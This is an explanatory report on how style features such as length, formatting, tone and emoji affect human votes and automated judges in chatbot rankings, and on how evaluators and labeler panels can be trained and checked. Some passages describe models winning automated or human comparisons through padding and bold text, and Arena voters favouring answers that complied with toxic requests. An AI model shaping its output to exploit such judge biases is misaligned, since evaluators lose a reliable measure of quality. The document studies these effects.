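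Lists, headings and bold text each added only 3 to 5 points per standard deviation. These figures may understate the effect of formatting, because long answers tend to have more of it and the regression splits the credit between formatting and length. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Zilinskas and colleagues found a similar overlap among formatting features in French votes.

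Suppose model P beats model Q in 60% of votes, a lead of 70 points, and P's answers are usually one standard deviation longer. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length. With the remaining 27-point lead, P would be expected to win 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

Before the adjustment, GPT-4o mini, Grok-2 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were tied for sixth. Afterwards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fourth, GPT-4o mini eleventh and Grok-2 mini eighteenth. Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth, and ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first.

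Although length had the largest coefficient, adjusting for formatting moved some models further in the ranking. Claude 3 Opus rose to eighth when LMSYS adjusted only for formatting and to fourteenth when it adjusted only for length. A model's movement depends on how much its answers differ from its opponents' as well as on the coefficient. If a model's answers are average in length, even a large length coefficient will barely change its score.

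Arena has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *RSI Arena*. Anyone can reproduce the method with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source package behind the rankings. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made an exception in August 2025 for models that search the web, showing their unadjusted scores by default because style had different effects there.

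The same regression can adjust for factors other than style. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into blind comparisons between two models. The answer on the left had an advantage in these votes, and so did models from the same company as the model in the earlier conversation. In May, Arena added a variable to the regression for each of these effects. *DSArena* (2026), a ranking of AI systems that analyze data, also adjusts for position and uses additional variables to test which features of a report correlate with winning.

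### Tone and emoji

By early 2025, newer models on Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. That April, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added tone and the number of emoji to the regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the tone of each model's side of a conversation on a five-point scale, from very negative (such as angry or sarcastic) to very positive (such as very cheerful or encouraging). The table shows the percentage of votes each row's tone won against each column's tone.

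| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very negative** | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| **Negative** | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| **Neutral** | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| **Positive** | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| **Very positive** | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

Answers with a very positive tone do best, but very negative answers beat neutral ones. Chen and colleagues think the very negative answers do well because people sometimes ask a chatbot to "roast" them and are disappointed if it won't. A single coefficient for each tone can't represent this, because it stays the same whatever the person asked for.

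These win rates also reflect other differences between the models. If the best models are also the most cheerful, cheerful answers will win more often even if nobody cares about tone. The regression accounts for which model wrote each answer, and its coefficients for tone are small, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral. They imply that a very positive answer would beat a neutral one only about 53% of the time if the models and formatting were equal, compared with the actual figure of 64%. This estimate assumes that the researchers rescaled tone as LMSYS rescaled length, and that a tenth of answers were very positive and half were neutral.

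Length was still by far the strongest feature, with a coefficient of 0.238, while emoji had almost no effect (−0.004). Adjusting for all these features lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style.

### The same features with other voters

Longer answers also do better on other voting sites. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers votes by registered users of the company's own chat application. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its opponent, but only 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, from first place to fourth.

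Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model. Visitors to an AI conference and a website then voted on the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The agents then trained their chatbots further, and people voted in a second round.

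Huang and colleagues used Arena's four features in both rounds. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals, and the last row is calculated from the coefficients.

| | Arena, 2024 | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
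| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |
| Chance of winning with a lead of one standard deviation in all four | 58% | 66% | 67% |

Bold text seemed to matter in the first round but not in the second, while the importance of length more than doubled. These fits used only 795 and 1,096 votes, so chance could explain both changes. The combined effect of the four features was almost the same in both rounds. This is expected when features tend to occur together, because the votes can show how much a long, heavily formatted answer gains but not how much each feature contributes.

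Longer answers won 72% of the votes, but the length coefficient in the first round could still be zero. The chatbots that people preferred also tended to write longer answers with more formatting, so the regression attributed much of their advantage to length and formatting. Adjusting for style cut the gap between the agents' best and worst chatbots from 365 points to 208.

### Finding features without choosing them first

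Style control adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure. In the earlier example, model B gained 164 points over an equally accurate model by always sounding confident. If both models' answers had the same length and formatting, B would keep all 164 points after style control.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) had a program look for features instead. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. The result describes how the two answers differ, but people can't read it.

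They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from a few building blocks, called features. The network had 32 features for each dataset and used about four for a typical pair of answers. Because the network could use so few at a time, each feature had to capture a difference that came up repeatedly.

To find out what a feature meant, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs of answers in which the feature was strong and asked it to describe the difference, with "uses emojis" being a typical description. A smaller model then used only the description to judge which answer in each of 300 other pairs had more of the feature. The researchers kept the description if these judgments significantly matched the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 descriptions passed.

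Finally, a logistic regression tested whether each feature predicted people's choices when the difference in word count stayed the same. The researchers did this for seven datasets:

- Arena's votes
- Community Alignment, in which people had conversations guided by their values
- PRISM, which had the same instructions but used different models
- HH-RLHF, an early collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness
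- PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety
- the comparisons used to train the open Tulu 3 models
- Reddit comments, with upvotes in place of direct comparisons

Movva and colleagues scored predictions on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Predictions from their features averaged 0.672, while those from reward models trained on the same data averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward models' improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. They did especially well on Arena, scoring 0.700 against the reward model's 0.716, and badly on HH-RLHF, scoring 0.587 against 0.789.

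These percentages are shares of what a program can predict, not shares of people's reasons. Even the reward model gets many Arena votes wrong.

The method would probably miss differences in correctness. The researchers tried to remove prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness may decide those votes and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. If two answers to the nurse differed only in saying 7.5 ml or 8.5 ml, their embeddings would probably be almost the same. The results therefore can't show whether people care more about presentation than correctness.

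Movva and colleagues also compared the features with 5,000 explanations that labelers in Community Alignment wrote for their choices. In about 60% of the explanations, labelers mentioned at least one of the four features the program found in that pair, compared with 33% for four features it didn't find there. This partly supports the method, but Wu's experiment with swapped answers suggests that people's explanations aren't a reliable record of why they chose.

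### What a dataset can measure

Votes can reveal a preference for a feature only if the answers differ in that feature. If both answers always gave a nurse the correct dose, no number of votes could show whether nurses care about correct doses. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish a dataset's *measurable preferences*, the features that vary between the two answers, from its *expressed preferences*, the features that predict which answer people choose.

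PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the features that predict a win depend on where the answers come from. PRISM took its answers from 21 models. On topics such as abortion, the answers often differed in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values. Those answers were fairly consistent in style but differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget travel. A developer can check how the answers differ, and so which preferences they could reveal, before paying anyone to compare them.

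A feature may be missing from a list of winning features because people don't care about it, or because the answers were all alike in that respect.

### Opposite preferences in different datasets

Across the datasets, raters preferred direct answers that stayed on topic, and they preferred structured formatting. On Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points at the same length. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the predicted win rate by 48 points.

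Even that preference wasn't universal. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the labelers in Community Alignment preferred paragraphs, and no other feature they tested divided people as much.

Most other preferences depended on the dataset, and some were reversed:

| Feature | Helped in | Hurt in |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes in place of advice | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
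| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing or deflecting unethical requests | HH-RLHF | Arena |

The people, prompts and instructions varied between datasets, so these results don't show that Reddit users have a different sense of humor from paid labelers. Someone might enjoy a joke in a comment thread and dislike it in an answer to a medical question. But a developer who combines the datasets to train one model will give it contradictory examples.

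Refusing a request had the largest effect on Arena, lowering an answer's predicted win rate by 31 points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that one model had usually been right to refuse a toxic request, while the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. They also tended to reject answers that avoided sexual descriptions or role-play, even when the researchers excluded every pair with an explicit refusal.

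This is less surprising given that Arena's voters write their own prompts. Unlike third-party labelers, they have a stake in the request, so they are unlikely to vote for a model that won't provide what they asked for.

The researchers then reversed the votes on the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered votes scored 46.2% on a safety test, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original votes and 25% for guessing. The two models performed about the same on other tests. In the chatbot ranking, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. The altered ranking may be a better guide to which models are safe, but it no longer reflects what the voters preferred.

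### Why prediction doesn't show cause

These regressions show which features go with winning. They can't show whether adding a feature to an answer would make it win more often.

In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the answers, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the prompts. The labelers seem to have rejected the advice because it was irrelevant, and might well have welcomed it in answers to questions about saving energy. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the labelers described themselves as politically left or center.

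The effect of length is similarly hard to interpret because, as LMSYS points out, explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. If nurses prefer to see how a model calculated a dose, the longer answers that include the calculation will win more often. The length coefficient will then rise even if no nurse wants a longer answer for its own sake. Whether a site should remove this advantage from its scores depends on whether the explanation counts as part of an answer's quality.

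Scale AI found that its users preferred answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern. For instance, a model may take longer on some questions because it works through them more thoroughly, and people may prefer the better answers that result.

A randomized experiment could separate these explanations. A site could randomly delay some answers, or show the same answer with headings to half the voters and without them to the rest. Any consistent difference in votes would come from the delay or the headings. Borcherding and colleagues ran a similar experiment by adding compounds to beer, as did Park and colleagues by changing the tone of an explanation.

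In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Chen and colleagues' later work on tone was also observational. Length is the hardest of these features to test, because adding 200 words to an answer almost always changes what it says.

A developer can predict votes without knowing what causes them. A reward model, for example, can learn to penalize any mention of sustainability just because the topic often appears in losing answers.

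## Whether a preference for presentation is an error or part of quality

Compar:IA, like Arena, adjusts its ranking for length and formatting by default. On July 27, 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second place to 28th. Which of the two should rank higher therefore depends on whether voters were wrong to favor longer, more heavily formatted answers.

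### The case for removing the advantage

Headings and bold text are easy to see at a glance, but checking a detail such as a dose takes work. Termignon and colleagues warn that some Compar:IA voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting instead. Such voters may choose the longer or more confident answer even when the other contains equally good information.

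A developer can also make a model put headings and bold text in every answer without improving what the answers say. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Lists to Emojis* that changing the format is usually easier than improving the quality, so a ranking that rewards format is easy to exploit.

Length and preference can be poor guides to an answer's safety. In the clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, but preference scores were negatively associated with measures of safety. These results don't prove that people chose the answers for their length.

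On the view that a preference for presentation is an error, adjusting for style is like using colored lighting in a tasting booth. Researchers use the lighting to hide a drink's color when it could influence people's judgments of flavor.

### The case for keeping it

Formatting can make an answer easier to use. A nurse can find the volume faster if it is in bold, and can check the calculation more easily if the steps are numbered. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, on headings, emphasis and similar cues in teaching materials. On average, the cues helped people remember and apply the material and made it feel less demanding, though the studies didn't involve choosing between two answers.

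Longer answers may also be more complete. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. This is consistent with people wanting enough explanation but having little use for more.

Formatting also seems to matter more where it has a purpose. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning for coding requests but 6.1% lower odds for writing tasks. These figures are rough because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts by keyword, and about a third didn't fit any of their categories.

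Some readers say they value organization. Participants in *LLM or Human?* (2026) compared research abstracts written entirely by a person, entirely by a language model, or by a person and then edited by a model. Overall, 45% preferred the edited abstracts, while 27–28% preferred each of the other two kinds. Readers praised the edited abstracts' clearer organization, but also noticed that polish couldn't make up for missing evidence. The preference for edited abstracts came mainly from participants who had information about the abstracts' authorship, so it may partly reflect their views on using AI.

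What counts as presentation isn't always obvious. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, treats citations as a style variable, along with length, headings, lists and bold text. A citation can make a weak answer look authoritative, but it can also let a doctor check a claim, and adjusting for citations removes both advantages.

### Three ways to get the same votes

The two sides disagree about how presentation and votes are connected. There are at least three possibilities:

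- **Persuasion:** formatting → vote
- **Ease of use:** formatting → an answer that is easier to understand and use → vote
- **Shared cause:** a fuller explanation → a longer answer, and a fuller explanation → vote

Presentation can be linked to votes in three ways, and all three can happen at once. Formatting can persuade people to vote for an answer without making it more useful. It can also win votes by making the answer easier to use, and therefore better. Finally, a fuller explanation can both win votes and make an answer longer, in which case the length itself has no effect on the votes.

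Suppose answers with bold text win 55% of votes against answers without it. Every voter might slightly favor bold text itself. Or the answer with bold text might explain the problem better in one pair out of five and win 75% of those votes, while voters split evenly on the other four pairs, which also gives 55%. Removing the bold text would eliminate the advantage only in the first case, but a regression on the original votes could give the same coefficient for both.

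*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to estimate what an automated judge would prefer if both answers were the same length. The paper explicitly treats length as an unwanted way for the model to affect the verdict. The regression can't show that this effect is unwanted.

### What the French votes show

The Compar:IA study, published in September 2026, is the most detailed attempt to separate these features in people's votes. Zilinskas and colleagues used 137,293 French votes to compare 116 models. They measured only the text each person could see when voting.

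Besides formatting and length, they measured readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. For vocabulary, a program calculates the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50 consecutive words and averages the results. Unlike a simple count of distinct words, this measure hardly depends on an answer's length.

The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with a difference of one standard deviation in each feature, after allowing for which models wrote the answers. The last column uses the 127,092 votes that had all the measurements.

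| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

An 11.0% increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 52.6%, and a 16.8% increase raises it to 53.9%. These are leads of about 18 and 27 points on a ranking scale.

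The associations with bold text and vocabulary variety were the most stable when the researchers changed the analysis. Voters have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, so glancing at the layout doesn't easily explain the vocabulary result. But answers with more varied vocabulary may also contain more specific information, which could be another shared cause, in this case of both the vocabulary and the votes.

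Adjusting for everything moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, while gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48. These changes show how sensitive the ranking is to the adjustment, but not whether a model's original or adjusted position is right.

In the full analysis, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of a response being preferred when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after two or more. For vocabulary variety, the increases were 16.2% and 13.7%, a difference that chance could explain.

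One explanation is that voters rely on layout until they have better evidence, such as how a model responds to a correction. Layout could then be persuading voters, or it could be making answers easier to use, if headings and bold text help most when people are first finding their way around an answer. Voters also chose whether to continue, so longer conversations may have involved different people and questions from the start.

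### Agreement with capability benchmarks

If formatting misleads voters, removing its influence might bring the ranking closer to those from tests with correct answers. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks, which are standard tests of model ability. The table shows the rank correlation between each benchmark and three versions of the Compar:IA ranking.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
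|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (combines many tests) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
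| Aider Polyglot (programming in several languages) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with each of the seven benchmarks than the raw ranking did, but every 95% interval for the difference included zero. For the Epoch index, the interval ran from a fall of 0.079 to a rise of 0.054. Seven results in the same direction are also weaker evidence than they look, because they all compare the same two rankings and many models appear in several benchmarks.

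Even a clear difference wouldn't settle the argument. Suppose newer models are more capable and also use more bold text. People who voted for bold text without reading the answers would put the capable models near the top of the ranking. Removing the effect of bold text would reduce the ranking's agreement with benchmarks, even though the voters had judged only by appearance.

The opposite result would be just as ambiguous. If weaker models used more bold text, adjusting for it could improve agreement with benchmarks even if the bold text helped readers. The result depends partly on which models format heavily, and that has nothing to do with why people vote as they do.

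Benchmarks also leave out much of what a reader may value. A test of advanced science can show whether a model finds the right answer, but not whether a nurse can follow its explanation. The comparison with the Epoch index didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, so it can't show whether their large moves brought them closer to their real capability.

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with four versions of Arena's. Adjusting for formatting increased agreement with all four, by 0.008 to 0.072, but again every interval included zero. Arena's rankings also come from people's votes, so closer agreement wouldn't show that either site was measuring capability.

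### An experiment that could decide

Zilinskas and colleagues call for the kind of randomized experiment that LMSYS had hoped to run. One group of voters would see an answer with bold text and headings, and the other would see the same words without formatting. Both groups would compare it with the same opposing answer.

If removing the formatting changed the odds by 11%, a site would need about 7,700 votes in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the effect. Arena could easily collect that many, but paying labelers for them would be expensive.

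Votes alone would show whether formatting affects which answer people prefer, but not whether it should. The experiment would also need to test how well people can use each version. For example, nurses could read one version, write down the volume they would give and explain how to check it, while the researchers record mistakes and the time taken.

| Result of adding formatting | What it would mean |
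|---|---|
| Votes don't change | Formatting wasn't winning votes itself, and an adjustment removes credit for something that goes with it |
| Votes increase, and people use the answer better | Formatting is part of the answer's quality |
| Votes increase, but people use the answer no better | People like the look, or wrongly take it as a sign of quality |

The last result would still leave open whether the preference is a matter of taste or an error. Someone can prefer a neat page without being mistaken, but she is mistaken if the layout convinces her that the incorrect figure of 8.5 ml is right. Some of the answers in the experiment should therefore contain errors, to distinguish the two cases.

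The experiment could also test the explanation for longer conversations, which is that people rely on formatting mainly when they know little else about a model. If that is right, adding formatting should change more votes after one exchange than after several.

### Human tests with the content held roughly constant

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came close to this kind of experiment in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length or structure, and then rewrite each result to reduce that feature, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. They tested 100 pairs for each feature. For length, structure, jargon and agreement with the user, three online workers judged each pair and the majority decided.

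The longer version won 33.7% of the 89 length pairs with a clear verdict. The more structured version won about 90% of the 95 structure pairs with a clear verdict. The version with more jargon won 20.9%, and the version that agreed more with the user won about half.

These are majority verdicts, which exaggerate individual preferences. If every pair were alike and nobody called a tie, a 90% majority would mean that about 80% of individual votes went to the structured version. The 33.7% for length would mean about 39%, so both would still be well away from an even split.

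The result for length suggests that people don't favor longer answers just for their length. On Arena and Compar:IA, the extra words may often contain something useful, whereas in the experiment GPT-4o was told to make answers longer and change nothing else. In one example, it replaced a plain sentence about exercise with a clumsy one about "cardiovascular system functionality". So the experiment is better evidence that people dislike padding than that they dislike long answers.

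Ordinary preference data can be misleading about features such as jargon. In a sample of the data used to train reward models, which Bharadwaj and colleagues treat as human choices, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. But when the two answers otherwise said much the same thing, the one with jargon was at a large disadvantage. The answers with jargon in the original data may also have been more expert.

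Structure did well in both kinds of data, so people probably respond to the structure itself. The experiment can't show whether structure persuaded them or made the answers easier to use. The instructions told participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" and to justify their choices in detail, which may have made formatting matter more than it would in an ordinary vote.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a weaker preference in a much smaller human test. It compared answers in plain prose with versions that had the same content but used Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. Two annotators, one of them Soumik, judged 30 pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. With only 60 judgments, this is compatible with no preference. The finding is hard to reconcile with Bharadwaj and colleagues' result for structure, but the two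 studies used different rewrites, and Bharadwaj and colleagues may have changed the organization of the answers as well as their appearance.

*From Lists to Emojis* also reports a human preference for formatting, but its human evidence comes from ordinary Arena votes. Across 49,865 comparisons, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winners and 31.7% of losers, and bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. Zhang and colleagues also made pairs that differed in only one feature, but only automated judges compared them. The human figures therefore do not rule out any of the three explanations.

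The evidence that tone persuades people, which comes from the experiments on assertiveness, is better than the evidence that layout does. A site therefore has more reason to correct for confident wording than for headings.

### What automated judges prefer

Many developers use language models to compare answers because models are cheaper than people. The models' preferences can't replace human ones here, because in several experiments that held content constant, models responded more strongly to presentation than people did.

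On Soumik's 30 pairs, four of the five automated judges chose the Markdown version 73–97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the human figure. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emoji 86.75% of the time, counting ties as half.

Zhang and colleagues also give examples in which adding formatting reversed GPT-4's verdict. In one, two answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more formal mathematics. After the researchers added bold text to the other answer, without changing its calculation, GPT-4 preferred that one. This is direct evidence that formatting can decide an automated judge's verdict, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of human judges.

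Automated judges differ more on length. In Soumik's larger test, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models favored padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter version. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so a judge can penalize padding and still reward completeness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. But the models chose the structured version about as often as people did. Reward models that agree with people on one feature may therefore disagree with them on another.

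Dubois and colleagues showed how easily a model could exploit an automated judge's preference for length. A GPT-4 model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when instructed to be concise, and 64.3% when instructed to give as much detail as possible. Adjusting for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

The adjustment also raised the automated ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena didn't yet adjust its own ranking for style, so the change brought the automated ranking closer to one based on people's raw votes. This suggests that the judge gave length more weight than people did, but not that people were wrong to give it any weight.

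### Which ranking to use

The raw ranking is better for predicting which model people will prefer when they see its answers as written. A company launching a general chatbot may want to know that, whatever people's reasons.

A ranking adjusted for formatting is more useful when readers won't see the original layout. A voice assistant can't convey bold text, and a hospital may put every answer into its own template. In these cases the original formatting has no value, even if it was useful to the people who voted. The adjusted ranking can also help a developer find out whether a new version of a model won mainly because its answers looked different.

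Adjusting for length needs more caution than adjusting for formatting. People rejected padded answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, so at least some of the advantage of longer answers in ordinary votes probably comes from their content. A ranking that adjusts for length may therefore penalize a model for being thorough. Sites could publish the formatting adjustment separately, so that users can remove the effect of layout without also removing that of length.

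Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted versions of a public ranking side by side, choosing the adjustments in advance and stating what they remove. If a model has nearly the same rank in both, a buyer can ignore the dispute. If it moves 26 places, as Mistral Medium 2508 did, the buyer should compare some of its answers with and without formatting on the tasks the model would do.

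## What trained and expert judges add

Adjusting scores for style can't reveal an error that voters missed. To catch more errors, a developer has to change who judges the answers or how they judge them. Training teaches people to apply the same criteria in the same way, while expertise helps them recognize what is true. A pharmacist can work out that 8.5 ml is the wrong dose when a trained annotator may miss it, but the pharmacist's scores for clarity may vary more from day to day.

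### How a panel learns to judge

In *Effect of Product Involvement on Panels’ Vocabulary Generation, Attribute Identification* (2019), Elgaard, Mielby and colleagues trained 15 people to describe beer over four one-hour sessions. Seven of them drank craft beer and eight didn't normally drink beer. They tasted a plain lager and ten versions to which the researchers had added bitterness or a malty, fruity, sulfury or hoppy flavor at one of two strengths. Because the researchers knew what was in each glass, they could check whether a description was correct.

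Elgaard and colleagues first chose their panelists, using a questionnaire about drinking habits and turning away people who worked professionally with beer. Panel leaders often test candidates' senses too, for example by having them rank sugar solutions by sweetness.

A developer could screen labelers with 20 dose calculations, ten of them wrong, and count both the errors they catch and the correct answers they reject. Suppose one applicant flags eight wrong answers and one correct one, while another flags nine wrong and eight correct. The second applicant catches one more error, but only because she flags 17 of the 20 answers.

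Similarly, before training, both groups often recognized the strongly malty beer but also called many other beers malty. Elgaard and colleagues suspect that "malty" was a default answer for flavors people couldn't identify.

In the first training session, panelists tasted strong versions of the altered beers as labeled references. In the second, they wrote down words that helped them recognize each flavor and discussed those words as a group. Labelers need a similar discussion. If an answer gives the right volume but doesn't tell the nurse to shake the bottle, one labeler may call it inaccurate and another incomplete. The group has to decide which scale the omission belongs on.

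Reference answers should differ in one respect at a time, as the beers did. Four versions of an answer to the nurse would be enough to separate accuracy from organization:

| | Plain text | Headings, bold text and a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| **7.5 ml (correct)** | High accuracy, low organization | High accuracy, high organization |
| **8.5 ml (wrong)** | Low accuracy, low organization | Low accuracy, high organization |

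The well-organized wrong answer is the most useful for training, because it is the kind that a halo effect would lead labelers to overrate.

In the last two sessions, the panelists scored five unlabeled beers and then went over their individual results together. Feedback for labelers would depend on the property being scored. If a labeler misses a wrong dose, the panel leader can show her the calculation, but if she scores an answer's tone unusually low, the leader can only show her how the panel has agreed to use the scale.

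After training, the craft beer drinkers identified the main flavor significantly more often. The other group's improvement wasn't statistically significant, though both groups were small. Elgaard and colleagues also mapped how similar each group found the beers. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the two groups' maps rose from 0.73 to 0.93. Everyone took the training, so some of this improvement may have come from tasting the same beers again.

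Reference samples can also keep scores steady after training. In *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues, 2026), five trained panelists scored versions of a plant-based yogurt on four properties, from 0 to 15. Each session began with a briefing on the scales, and the panelists went back to a reference sample between yogurts.

Labelers could reread a reference answer at regular intervals in the same way. A developer could also mix reference answers into their ordinary work without telling them, to check whether they have become stricter or less careful.

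### Checking each judge

A panel leader checks whether each panelist can tell products apart, gives similar scores when tasting the same product again, and agrees with the rest of the panel. Suppose five labelers score the accuracy of a correct answer and a wrong one from 0 to 10, then score both again a week later:

| Labeler | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9, 9 | 3, 3 | Tells the answers apart and repeats her scores |
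| Ben | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | Repeats his scores but doesn't tell the answers apart |
| Carla | 9, 4 | 3, 8 | Reverses her judgment |
| David | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | Judges like Anna but more strictly |
| Ella | 3, 3 | 9, 9 | Is consistently wrong |

Agreement among labelers is a less reliable check for correctness than for style. If four labelers accept a wrong dose and the fifth, a pharmacist, rejects it, a developer who checks for agreement will single out the pharmacist for retraining. Developers should therefore check accuracy scores against answers with known errors, and use agreement mainly for properties such as tone.

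All these checks require individual scores. Thomas and colleagues combined their panelists' scores right after each tasting and didn't keep the individual ones, so nobody can now check whether one panelist was unreliable.

### A trained panel and an untrained one

*Application of Rasch Analysis in Sensory Difference Testing* (Ariakpomu, 2025) compared seven professional chocolate tasters with 24 students. Everyone rated three chocolate spreads three times each for sweetness, saltiness, and orange, milky and cocoa flavor. The tasters had at least two years' experience with chocolate products and had two more training sessions for this test. They developed the list of properties using a different spread so they wouldn't get used to the test spreads.

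Ariakpomu analyzed the scores with a Rasch model, which is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that

log-odds of a score of k rather than k − 1 = product's intensity + property's intensity + judge's leniency + session effect − threshold for k

The separate term for leniency lets the model adjust for strict and generous judges. A product's intensity here combines all five properties.

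The tasters' ratings put two of the spreads at −0.51 and −0.54 and the third at −0.86, each with a standard error of 0.10. The gap between −0.51 and −0.86 is about 2.5 times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The students also rated the third spread lowest, but the differences between their ratings weren't significant, even though there were more than three times as many students as tasters.

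The students may still have tasted a difference, since one spread had no orange flavoring and a combined score can hide a difference in one flavor if another flavor offsets it. Besides being trained, the tasters did this for a living and spread their sessions over two days, while the students did everything in one day. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of an experienced panel than for the value of two training sessions.

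Individual tasters weren't much more regular than students. Ariakpomu flagged two of the seven tasters and nine of the 24 students because their scores were either much more erratic than the model predicted or suspiciously predictable. Some untrained people may therefore already judge fairly steadily, and a developer could use these checks to find them.

### Expertise without training in judging

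People can know a product well and still describe it poorly. In a study by Elgaard and colleagues, craft beer drinkers identified the hoppy beers only 14% of the time before training. Guessing among the five flavors would have given 20%.

Specialists can also use the same scale differently. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 100 outputs without knowing which model produced them. One expert was consistently stricter and scored in steps of five. That expert's highest scores on the four parts of the harm score were 20, 20, 15 and 20, while the other two experts went up to 25.

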